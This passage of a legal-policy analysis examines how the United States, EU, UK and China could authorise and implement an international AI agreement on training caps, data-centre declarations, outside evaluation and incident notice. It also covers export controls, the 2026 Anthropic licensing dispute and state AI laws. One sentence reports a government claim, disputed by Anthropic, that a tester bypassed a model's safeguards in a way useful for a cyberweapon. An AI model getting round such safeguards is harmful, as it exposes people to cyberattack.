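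The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (March 2026) found that the State Department had relied mostly on statutes to authorise its executive agreements. Where a statute did not mention international agreements, the department generally did not explain how the statute authorised one. For non-binding texts, it cited only the President's Article II authority to represent the country in foreign affairs. The Service updated the paper in September and found the same pattern in reports up to July 2026. One of the non-binding texts was a multilateral understanding on the responsible military use of AI.

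*International Commitments* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, covers 311 agreements and non-binding texts that the State Department reported to Congress between October 2023 and March 2025. Nearly a third were reported late, by an average of more than two monthly reports.

The act does not give Congress a vote either. The Cato Institute's *Congress Can't Police Foreign Deals It Doesn't Know About* points out that "transparency is not the same as consent". The Secretary must identify any new legislation that an agreement needs, but only in the report that follows its entry into force. If a president brought the example agreement into force alone, Congress might not receive formal notice that the training cap required a statute until the United States was already obligated to B to observe the cap.

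### The example agreement in Washington

Suppose State A is the United States and its government wants all four clauses to be legally binding. The President could plausibly claim the authority to make some of the promises alone, but would need companies to cooperate to keep most of them.

| Clause | What the executive could probably do already | What would need Congress |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Training cap | Hold back federal agencies' own runs; set conditions for some federal funding | Ban private runs above the cap and create a licence that takes account of B's decision |
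| 2. Data centres | Declare the government's own civilian sites; collect some information from companies | Require every large private site to register and allow officials to share confidential business data with B |
| 3. Outside evaluation | Arrange tests with developers that agree to them | Make evaluation compulsory before any release |
| 4. Incident notice | Tell B about incidents that officials already know of | Make companies report quickly enough for the government to meet the 24-hour limit |

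The argument for presidential authority is strongest for Clause 4, because passing a warning to another government is ordinary diplomacy. The President could safely promise to forward information within 24 hours of officials learning it. Keeping a promise to give notice within 24 hours of the incident itself would depend on companies that might not discover it for weeks.

Clause 2 would probably need a mix of authorities. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI, lists the Defense Production Act, export controls and conditions on federal funding among the more promising statutes for overseeing AI. None of them was written to create a public register of data centres, and a power to collect a company's information does not automatically include a power to give it to a foreign rival.

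On clause 3, Lawfare, a site on law and national security, found it hard to assess whether the President could order the vetting of models, because the administration had not explained its reading of the law. Legislation would remove the doubt. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* describes a bipartisan discussion draft from June 2026 that would require independent verification as part of a new federal framework for frontier AI. If Congress enacted something similar, clause 3 could rest largely on existing law, although Congress would still be wise to authorise the promise to B.

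Clause 1 plainly requires an act of Congress. The Institute for Law & AI concluded that even a robust system of oversight would almost certainly require new legislation, and a cap on private research goes further than oversight. B's veto raises another problem. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), environmentalists asked a federal appeals court to enforce pesticide limits that the parties to the Montreal Protocol had agreed on after the United States ratified the treaty. The court refused to treat those later decisions as domestic law, partly because it doubted that Congress could hand lawmaking to an international body.

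Congress could avoid this difficulty with a statute that leaves the licensing decision to an American official and requires that official to refuse any run above the cap unless B has approved it. A laboratory could still argue that B was exercising American regulatory power. But Congress would have written the rule, B could not change the cap, and courts have often let Congress make a domestic rule depend on foreign events.

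The safest route for the whole agreement is therefore a congressional-executive agreement combined with a licensing law. A Senate treaty would be just as valid, but it would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate and then, at least for clause 1, a statute passed by both houses.

### The European Union

The European Union can make only the agreements that its member states have empowered it to make. Some of its powers are express, such as the power its founding treaties give it to conclude trade agreements. Others are implied. The leading case on implied powers is *ERTA* (1971), which concerned an agreement with other European countries on the working hours of lorry drivers.

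The member states had negotiated that transport agreement themselves. The European Commission argued that the Community, the EU's forerunner, should have done so, although its founding treaty did not mention transport agreements with non-member countries. The Court of Justice held that the Community's power to make common transport rules implied a power to make agreements with non-member countries on the same subject. Once those rules existed, member states could no longer make agreements with non-member countries that affected them. The Court still ruled against the Commission in this case, because the negotiations had begun years earlier and changing the negotiator might have made them fail.

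Article 216 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union now includes implied powers of this kind. They matter for AI because the EU's AI Act already contains common rules, under which providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate those models and report serious incidents. France or Germany would therefore have trouble signing clauses 3 and 4 without the EU, since an outside agreement on the same duties could affect those rules.

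The EU's power over Clause 1, the cap on training runs, is less certain. The AI Act sets no maximum size for a training run, and it mostly exempts research until a developer puts a model on the market or into use. Member states could argue that they still have power over a cap, and national security remains their responsibility. The likely compromise is a mixed agreement, which the EU and its 27 members all join. This would settle the dispute about powers but add 27 national ratification procedures.

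When the EU itself makes an agreement, the Council, which represents the national governments, authorises the negotiations, signature and conclusion. The European Parliament must consent if the agreement covers a field in which ordinary EU legislation needs its approval, as AI regulation does. Any member state or main EU institution involved can ask the Court of Justice beforehand whether a planned agreement is compatible with the founding treaties. If the Court finds that it is not, the EU cannot join until the agreement or the treaties change. American negotiators have no equivalent procedure because federal courts do not give advisory opinions.

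### The United Kingdom

British ministers can make treaties, but Parliament has a limited power to block ratification. Under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, the government must normally put a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days. If the House of Commons votes against ratification, ministers must explain why they still want it and wait another 21 sitting days. The Commons can repeat this vote indefinitely. The House of Lords can only require ministers to explain.

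This is weaker than it sounds. The act does not require a debate or a vote, the government largely controls the Commons timetable, and ministers can skip the procedure in exceptional cases if they give reasons. The procedure also applies only to treaties that need ratification or an equivalent step. If A were the United Kingdom and the example agreement took effect on signature, ministers could bind the country without first putting the text before Parliament.

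Under the rule in *Miller*, the training cap would still need legislation before it bound a London laboratory. British governments usually have such legislation in place before they ratify, so Parliament's main influence comes from its control of that legislation. Clause 4 might need little new law if the government promised only to share information it already had.

### China

China's treaty-procedure law of 1990 divides treaty-making between the legislature and the government. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which acts for the legislature between its annual sessions, decides whether to ratify treaties and important agreements. These include agreements that conflict with existing Chinese laws and those whose parties have agreed to require ratification. The State Council, China's cabinet, approves many others, and ministries can make agreements within their own responsibilities.

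A binding training cap would probably be important enough to require ratification by the Standing Committee, but an arrangement between two ministries to exchange incident reports might not be. The formal vote is unlikely to be the main obstacle to either, since the Communist Party leads foreign policy and the Standing Committee rarely refuses what the leadership wants. B may therefore learn more about an agreement's prospects from the level at which the Party approved it than from which body ratified it.

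The Foreign Relations Law of 2023 also requires China to perform its treaties in good faith and take suitable measures to implement them, but treaties may not contradict its constitution, and implementation may not harm its sovereignty, security or public interests. A foreign negotiator might reasonably worry about the last condition, because a government could describe almost any inspection of a data centre as a threat to security. Chinese officials might have to obey that condition at home, but it would not by itself excuse China for breaking an agreement with B. If China wanted a security exception, it would need to get one into the agreement.

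### Does the power to sign create the duty?

The American, European, British and Chinese rules all support part of the domestic-authority view. The United States can make promises only through people, and its constitution determines which people. If no American official could conclude agreements, B could not acquire a right to the training cap by negotiating with one.

A rule about who may sign an agreement is different from the rule that makes the agreement binding. A company's articles may authorise a director to sign a lease, but contract law obliges the company to pay the rent. If the shareholders amend the articles to remove the director's power, existing leases still bind the company. Similarly, Congress could withdraw the President's authority to make AI agreements without cancelling one already in force.

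According to The ALI Adviser, Senate treaties and executive agreements have the same status in international law. This helps test the two views, because if the duty to B came from the US Constitution, one would expect it to be stronger after a vote of 67 senators than after a president's signature alone. The choice of route affects how secure the agreement is in American politics and whether courts will apply it, but it doesn't change B's right to performance.

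*Medellín* separates the two sources of law even more clearly, because the Supreme Court accepted that the United States had a duty that no domestic rule allowed it to enforce against Texas. The Justice Department's 1996 opinion (as copied on the Medical and Public Health Law Site) also distinguishes a treaty's effect in domestic law from the obligation it creates between the parties.

International law relies partly on national constitutions to identify who speaks for a state, and a defender of the domestic-authority view can cite this in support. But Nigeria remained bound by its head of state's signature even though, by its own account, its constitution required an approval that he never obtained. If the obligation came from constitutional authority, a signature without that authority could not bind a state.

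## What national regulators can already order on training, chips and testing

An official with full constitutional power to sign the example agreement also needs some legal authority over the companies that could break it. None of the main AI laws in the United States, the European Union or China limits the size of a training run. But regulators in all three already control something a developer needs before or after a training run, such as chips or permission to offer the finished model. State A could use such powers to comply with part of the agreement without passing a new law, or to impose similar limits without any agreement.

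### Chips: American export controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the US Department of Commerce require a licence to send certain goods, software or technology abroad. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these licences. Exporters need one to supply advanced AI chips to a company based in China or any other country under an American arms embargo. BIS (2026) reminded exporters in May that this requirement depends on where the company or its parent is headquartered, not on the delivery address.

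Chinese laboratories could still rent computing power from data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. BIS advised in 2009 and 2014 that selling computing as a service was not an export, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows that exemption. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that provides Chinese or other covered companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance".

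BIS calculates these units by multiplying a chip's peak speed by the length of the numbers it processes. The threshold equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chips. If each did 10^15 useful operations a second, they would take about 42 years to reach the 10^27 FLOP cap in clause 1. Any foreign data centre that could train a model near the cap for a Chinese laboratory is therefore far above the threshold.

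The US licensing rule on remote access to advanced computing binds data-centre owners as well as exporters. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an owner abroad who starts renting installed chips to a covered company needs authorisation, even though the chips have not moved. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule covers remote access used to train models for those companies.

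The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews export licence applications case by case and can attach conditions to a licence. It could license exports to a data centre in State C on condition that nobody uses the centre for a training run above 10^27 FLOP, or that an outsider evaluates any model trained there. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lists fulfilling the country's "declared international obligations" among the purposes of export control, so a treaty with State B would strengthen the case for such a condition.

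The current US export rule depends on who the customer is, not the size of the training run. It also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia and four other countries, but exempts recipients headquartered in the United States if the supplier sends monthly reports to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). An American laboratory could use that exemption to train in Malaysia. If it trained in Texas, it would export nothing, so BIS could not use these controls to stop a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

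BIS may also have exceeded its powers. It had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it authority over remote access. The House passed it in January 2026, but it has not become law. WilmerHale therefore thinks it is unclear whether the existing statute supports the whole rule. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. The parts of the rule that control new shipments are fairly safe, because sending a chip abroad is plainly an export. BIS will have more trouble defending a licence requirement for a foreign company that changes how it uses chips it already owns.

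### Models: the order of June 2026

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directed federal agencies to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. Under Section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory licence for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models. The order therefore does not support a training cap, and it supports government testing only of models that developers choose to submit.

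President Trump signed the order on 2 June. Ten days later, the Commerce Department told the AI developer Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government said a tester had bypassed Fable's safeguards in a way that could help someone operate a cyberweapon, while Anthropic said the method had revealed only minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Commerce dropped the licence requirement in a letter of 30 June, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

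Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says the department has sent such letters fairly regularly about sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but that none had been as broad as this one.

### Is using a model an export?

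The letter was lawful only if letting a foreigner use a model counts as an export. The regulations treat a company's release of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that ordinary use of a model is a release. The user sends a question and receives an answer, but never sees the model's code or its weights, the numbers that training produces. BIS itself said in 2016 that merely having potential access to technology is not a release.

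The government could answer that users can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the replies. But under the same regulations, giving a foreigner object code (the form of a program that a computer runs) does not count as a release, even though an expert can sometimes recover the source code from it.

Rozenshtein suggests the government could instead argue that some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology, such as instructions for building a cyberattack tool. That would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify a ban on all foreign use only if the company's filters could not be trusted to catch them. He considers the order's legal basis plausible, while Harvard Law Review calls it novel and uncertain. Harvard Law Review has the better argument about the letter Commerce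 actually sent, because the letter named the two models but no category of answers. The letter also relied on a provision about military-intelligence users in certain countries, which hardly explains a ban on every foreigner.

Model weights are a much easier case, since anyone who has them can run the model. In January 2025 the Biden administration required licences to export the weights of the most powerful unpublished models. Wiley Rein (2025) described the aim as keeping malicious actors from obtaining such models. The November 2026 rule removed that control.

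### Licensing without a statute?

On 26 June 2026, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. The government reportedly approved a general release on 8 July. The liberal Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that, after what happened to Anthropic, such requests are voluntary in name only. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) calls the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise".

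Companies do face pressure, but a developer has no general legal duty to apply for permission before releasing a model to Americans. A developer that refused the government's request would break no rule until it received its own letter. Just Security argues that the June order invoked no statute that could support a permit system, and that courts would quickly block such a system without plausible statutory backing.

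State B should not rely on this arrangement. The administration finished the testing framework in August but had not published it by 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was not known which models the framework covers. B could not tell which tests American models face, or whether the next laboratory would give in to an informal request.

Outside evaluation has since moved closer to being a requirement. In September the heads of the leading AI companies signed an accord with the president that provides for internal and external safety auditors, but *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) describes it as voluntary. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body, the SI Force, has set 31 December as the deadline for developers to hire external auditors.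 It also describes three proposals in Congress that would create a regulator with power to block dangerous models.

A fourth bill, the American AI Security Act, would make developers give the National Security Agency access to a model before release. The agency would have 30 days to review it, with a possible 30-day extension. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* points out that the developer could release the model if the government missed its deadline. The bill would do much of what clause 3 requires, but a laboratory could finish a training run far above the cap before the review began.

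### Training and testing: Europe, China and the American states

Other legislatures have passed laws that apply to model developers directly.

| Law | Who is bound | What it requires or allows officials to order | Outside evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | Providers that put general-purpose models on the EU market, with the strictest duties normally starting at 10^25 FLOP | Testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports; the European Commission can restrict or recall a model | The Commission can appoint independent experts to test a model |
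| China's interim measures on generative AI (2023) | Companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China | Lawful training data; a security assessment and official filing for services that could influence public opinion; officials can inspect and suspend services | No general duty to use an independent evaluator |
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, with most duties limited to those with over $500 million in annual revenue | A published safety framework, a report on each new model and notice of serious incidents | Large developers must disclose how far outside evaluators took part |
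| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | A published safety framework and notice of serious incidents within 72 hours | Not required |
| Illinois's SB 315 (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Duties similar to California's | Annual independent audits from 2028 |

The thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP are below the example agreement's cap, and crossing them triggers duties rather than a ban. The EU comes closest to supervising training itself. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross 10^25 FLOP, and it may learn this before the run ends. But the Commission's strongest power is to keep a finished model off the European market. That power can't stop a laboratory in Paris from training a model it never offers to anyone.

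The act leaves routine testing to the provider. But a code of practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply with it, generally calls for outside evaluators for the riskiest models. A signatory does not need one if its model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator.

China's measures do not cover a company or research institute that develops a model without offering it to the public, so they do not apply to a large internal training run. The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a national standards committee published in 2024 and revised in 2025, discusses much more of what worries the drafters of AI treaties, including loss of human control over AI. But it is guidance, and an official could not cite it as authority to stop a run. A Chinese laboratory would probably obey an informal government instruction anyway. As with American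 requests, B could not see what the instruction was or when the government had withdrawn it.

California has the closest match to clause 4. A developer there must normally report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The time is counted from when the developer discovers the danger. The report goes to an American authority, so A would still need a way to pass it on to B. The European code's deadlines range from two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

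An Illinois audit could help A show that a developer follows its own safety procedures. It would not satisfy clause 3 unless the auditor also tested each model before release.

### Rules that reach abroad

Under *Lotus*, a state may not enforce its laws in another country without permission, but it has more freedom to make laws about what happens there. Most governments accept such laws if the state has a real link to the matter, for example because the person is its national or the conduct causes serious harm in its territory. The EU relies on the link to its market, so a developer in California has duties under the AI Act if it offers a model in the EU, and can avoid them by not offering it there.

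The United States bases its chip controls on the origin of the product, which is a more disputed basis for jurisdiction. The controls can apply to a sale entirely outside the United States that involves no American, as Mondaq's *BIS Rule Significantly Expands Reach Of Entity List Export Controls* (2025) explains. They also cover many chips made abroad with American technology.

European governments rejected this reasoning in 1982, when the Reagan administration tried to stop foreign companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community objected that goods and technology have no nationality, so the United States could not use them to claim power over whoever held them abroad. A court in The Hague ordered Sensor, the Dutch subsidiary of a Texan company, to deliver its equipment despite the American ban, and the administration lifted the measures that November.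 Many governments have since tolerated similar rules on chips, though this may be more because they need the chips than because they believe the rules are lawful.

BIS cannot enforce its rules inside C, but it can cut off future supplies and punish companies that do business in the United States. C could respond by ordering its companies not to comply, as China has been able to do under its blocking rules since 2021. A data centre might then break one country's law by obeying the other's.

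This power also depends on buyers preferring American chips. In 2025 BIS warned that using advanced Chinese chips, such as Huawei's Ascend, "risks violating" its rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). A laboratory in China that trains on Chinese chips has little reason to fear losing access to Nvidia's. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) conclude in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that the United States cannot use export controls to stop frontier AI from spreading, but could regulate it better at home. This conclusion is consistent with a training cap, since A's clearest authority is over training runs in its own territory.

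### Constitutional objections

American developers can argue that rules on models restrict free speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, and recommends that any licensing system include speech protections either way. The nearest precedent comes from the 1990s, when the government required the mathematician Daniel Bernstein to get a licence before publishing the source code of an encryption program. A panel of federal appeals judges ruled in 1999 that this violated the First Amendment. The court withdrew the ruling so it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In 2000 a different appeals court held that source code is protected speech.

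A cap on training compute is easier to defend than a ban on releasing a model because it limits how many operations a laboratory performs, regardless of what the model may later write. A laboratory could object that it cannot create the model without the training run, but courts are more willing to accept a rule that ignores the content of speech than one that blocks a release because of what the model might tell its users.

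Secret orders also raise questions of fair procedure. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the usual public-notice requirements and from ordinary judicial review. A company that receives a letter can challenge it mainly by claiming that the government violated the Constitution or exceeded its authority under the statute.

US states have less freedom than the federal government to act for foreign-policy reasons. In 2000 the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that penalised companies for doing business in Burma, because it interfered with federal policy. California can make developers publish their safety plans, but it would find it very hard to defend a statute that let a foreign government veto a training run in San Francisco.

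### Military projects and changes of policy

Most of these powers do not apply to a government's own military work. The EU AI Act excludes systems and models used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. China's measures do not cover a military model that the public cannot use, and a US state cannot regulate the Pentagon's laboratories. US nuclear law has the same gap, since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses commercial reactors but not the government's weapons plants.

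A government can limit its own projects by order, without a licensing law, so this is legally the simplest part of clause 1 to carry out. It is also the part B would find hardest to check, because A might enforce the cap strictly against every company while its defence ministry trained a larger model in a classified data centre.

American policy since 2023 also shows how quickly one government can change its rules:

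- In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.
- Biden's worldwide licensing rule for chips and model weights, announced that same month, gave companies until 15 May to comply. The new administration said just before the deadline that it would not enforce the rule, and formally repealed it in November 2026.
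- In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell certain chips, including Nvidia's H200, to China. Baker McKenzie (2026) reports that it now decides case by case if the exporter meets strict conditions, one of which is testing by a third party in the United States.

BIS has also reinterpreted its 2023 rules. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), it now says they already prohibited renting advanced chips to Chinese companies through data centres in third countries, although many companies had read them differently.

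Some of these changes may have been good policy, but none gave a legal claim to a state without an agreement with the United States on the subject, even if that state had restricted its own laboratories relying on the old rule.

### Why inspectors need a statute

Clause 2 only requires A and B to declare their large data centres. Each would want to check the other's declarations, which would require its inspectors to enter private buildings. A treaty can oblige A to admit B's inspectors, but if A is a dualist state, the treaty itself gives them no right to enter without the building owner's consent.

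In the United States, the Fourth Amendment is an additional obstacle because it protects people and businesses from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that federal safety inspectors need a warrant if a business refuses to admit them, though they can get one by showing that they chose the site under a neutral plan. A treaty cannot remove this protection, because the Court ruled in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that international agreements do not override constitutional rights.

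Under the US statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, officials first ask the owner of a chemical plant for consent to inspect it. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, they can obtain an administrative warrant, which does not require evidence of wrongdoing. The convention also lets one country demand a "challenge" inspection of a site it suspects in another. If the owner refuses a challenge inspection, American officials need a criminal warrant, which requires probable cause. That could be hard to show if the accusing country has good intelligence that it cannot reveal to an American judge.

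British law is more favourable to the inspectors. Under the Chemical Weapons Act 1996, once a minister issues an authorisation, inspectors have the rights of entry and inspection described in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Checking a data centre would require further powers. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally store a snapshot of the model they are training. Developers would keep a record of each run, and inspectors would examine a sample of chips and repeat parts of the training to check whether the record was accurate. A law would have to require chip owners to keep the snapshot function switched on and developers to preserve their records. It would also have to let inspectors remove or test chips, and punish anyone who obstructed an inspection.

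The results could contain a laboratory's most valuable secrets, and perhaps data from other customers who rent the same machines. American officials commit a crime if they disclose confidential business information without legal authority, so Congress would have to specify what they could pass to B. Foreign inspectors would probably need immunity from lawsuits over their official work, along with strict duties of secrecy. Scher and colleagues propose a 24-hour deadline for inspecting suspected sites, which would be especially hard to meet because a judge might have to issue a warrant that same day.

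Implementing legislation can allow less than a treaty requires. The American chemical weapons statute lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and forbids inspectors to send samples to laboratories abroad. If Congress put similar exceptions into a law on data centres and the AI treaty did not contain them, the United States would breach the treaty whenever its officials used them to turn away another party's inspectors.

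## Non-binding understandings carried out under national law

Two governments can coordinate their AI rules without taking on legal obligations to each other. State A and State B might informally agree not to license training runs above 10^27 FLOP, and each would then put that limit into its own licensing rules. If State A later raised its limit, it would not be breaching an international obligation to State B.

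This model is closest to the domestic-authority view because all its legal force comes from national law. Zorn's picture of matching national laws accurately describes this arrangement, though it is a poor account of a treaty. The arrangement doesn't prove the domestic-authority view, because defenders of a separate source also accept that states may decline to make legal commitments. International law also supplies the test when governments disagree about whether they have made a legal commitment.

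### How to tell whether a text binds

The International Court of Justice decides whether a text is binding by asking whether the governments intended to create legal obligations, which it infers mainly from the wording and the circumstances. In May 1975 the prime ministers of Greece and Turkey issued a joint communiqué in Brussels stating that the Court should resolve their dispute over the Aegean seabed, and Greece then sued alone. In *Aegean Sea Continental Shelf* (1978), the Court accepted that a communiqué can be a binding agreement, but it found no commitment in this one that let Greece bring the case by itself. Nobody had signed or initialled the communiqué, and Turkey had only ever been willing to consider going to the Court jointly.

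In *Qatar v. Bahrain* (1994), by contrast, the Court held that signed minutes were a binding agreement. In December 1990 the foreign ministers of Qatar, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia had signed the minutes of a meeting in Doha about disputed islands and waters. The minutes reaffirmed earlier commitments, gave the Saudi king until May 1991 to find a solution, and allowed the parties to go to the Court after that. When Qatar did so, Bahrain argued that the minutes were just a record of negotiations. Its foreign minister said he had never meant to make a binding agreement, and that Bahrain's constitution required legislation for treaties about territory.

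The Court held that the minutes were a treaty because they listed commitments the governments had accepted, rather than merely summarising a discussion. The minister had signed such a text, so he could not later say that he had intended only a political understanding.

Officials who want a non-binding text have to make that clear when they draft it. British and American drafters usually write "participants" instead of "parties", "will" instead of "shall", and "comes into effect" instead of "enters into force". The safest method is to state in the text that it creates no legal obligations. Calling the text a memorandum is not enough. In 2017 the International Court of Justice treated a memorandum of understanding between Kenya and Somalia as a treaty, partly because it included a provision on its entry into force.

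A non-binding text can still affect a legal dispute. In a 1992 arbitration over landing charges at Heathrow airport, the tribunal held that a memorandum between the United States and the United Kingdom created no independent rights, but used it to interpret their binding agreement on air services. If A and B had a treaty with the training cap, a tribunal could similarly use an informal note on how to count FLOP to interpret the treaty.

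### When one government binds itself alone

A public statement can also bind the state that makes it, even if no other state promises anything in return. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand sued France over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. In 1974 the French president and several ministers announced that that summer's atmospheric tests would be the last. In *Nuclear Tests* (1974) the Court held that these statements legally bound France because its leaders had made them publicly and intended to be bound. No other state had to accept them. The Court then dismissed both cases because Australia and New Zealand had obtained what they wanted.

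The finding about intention is debatable because France had refused to take part in the case and its leaders had not described their announcement as a legal commitment. The Court itself warned against interpreting statements that limit a state's freedom too broadly.

In 1986 judges of the same Court refused to extend the ruling to a statement by Mali's president, who had told a journalist that Mali would accept a mediation commission's decision on its border with Burkina Faso. They reasoned that the two countries could have made an ordinary agreement if they had wanted to be bound. The same reasoning would probably apply if A's president announced a training cap during talks with B. A promise to the whole world never to let an AI system launch nuclear weapons would be closer to the French case.

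### The 2023 arrangement on chip-making equipment

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of machines for making advanced chips. It needed help from two allies, because the Dutch company ASML and Japanese companies such as Nikon and Tokyo Electron make some of the most important machines. On 27 January 2023, after talks in Washington, officials from the three countries reached an understanding.

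They published no text. According to press reports at the time, the Netherlands would stop ASML from selling China some of its deep-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon, and Japan would put similar limits on its own companies. An American commerce official acknowledged the deal but would not discuss it. What each government did publish was a national rule:

| State | National rule | In force | What it required |
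|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Ministerial order under its foreign trade law | 23 July 2023 | Licences for 23 types of equipment, with an easier procedure for 42 destinations that did not include China |
| Netherlands | Ministerial regulation under the EU's rules on dual-use goods | 1 September 2023 | Licences to export certain advanced machines to any country outside the EU |
| United States | Commerce Department rule revising its 2022 controls | 17 November 2023 | Licences for more types of equipment sent to China and other countries under an arms embargo |

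The Dutch and Japanese rules did not single out China, and both governments presented them as their own security decisions. Without the text of the arrangement, outsiders cannot apply the test from *Qatar v. Bahrain* to its wording. But the governments' conduct suggests that they did not intend a treaty.

The American response to a gap in the Dutch controls, which left out two of ASML's older machines, supports this reading. In October 2023 the United States issued a rule claiming authority over those machines if they contained any American parts and were going to an advanced chip factory, unless the exporting country controlled them itself. The United States did not publicly accuse the Netherlands of breaking a promise. In September 2024 the Dutch government brought both models under its own licensing system. The United States thus got a stricter Dutch rule by using its own export law, without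 needing a legal claim against its ally.

### Banking standards

An arrangement of this kind can last for decades, as the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision has. Central banks from the largest economies founded it in 1974, after the collapse of a German bank disrupted foreign-exchange markets. Under its charter, its decisions have no legal force. In 1988 it agreed that international banks should hold capital worth at least 8 per cent of their risk-weighted assets. The members wrote this ratio into their own laws and regulations, and more than a hundred countries eventually adopted it.

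The committee reviews its members' rules and publishes the results. In 2014 it judged the EU's rules "materially non-compliant" with its standards, but it could not order the EU to change them. Members also miss deadlines. They originally planned to introduce their 2017 reforms by 2022, but the EU applied most of them only in 2025, and Britain postponed them to 2027.

Bank supervisors have a strong reason to cooperate because a country can restrict foreign banks whose home supervision it distrusts. They can also examine audited accounts. A cap on AI training would be harder to carry out through a non-binding understanding, since a laboratory can train a model without publishing anything comparable to a balance sheet.

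### The network of AI institutes

Government institutes that test AI models have a looser arrangement. Their network first met in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not among them. In December 2025 the members changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The American and British institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names that year.

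The network mainly compares testing methods. In an early exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and found that small differences in how they ran a test could change the score. Work like this would help A and B accept each other's evaluations under clause 3 of the example agreement. But the network cannot demand a model from a developer or stop a release. Each institute depends on its own government's powers and on what developers agree to share.

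### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The United States and China, which have the leading AI laboratories, have relied on an even less formal method, in which each government issues its own account of what their leaders agreed. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November.

On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that Trump and Xi had agreed at their meeting that month to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of comments by specialists, one contributor treated a protocol on AI safety as still under discussion.

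Other reported results of that summit show why one government's account is weak evidence of an agreement. The White House claimed that the leaders had agreed that Iran cannot have a nuclear weapon and confirmed a shared goal of denuclearizing North Korea. According to Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*, Chinese statements affirmed neither claim.

The two accounts of the September summit match much more closely. The White House announced a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, in a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel, oppose tolls on int'l* (2026). Xinhua's short bulletin *Urgent* (2026) reported the same two results in nearly the same words.

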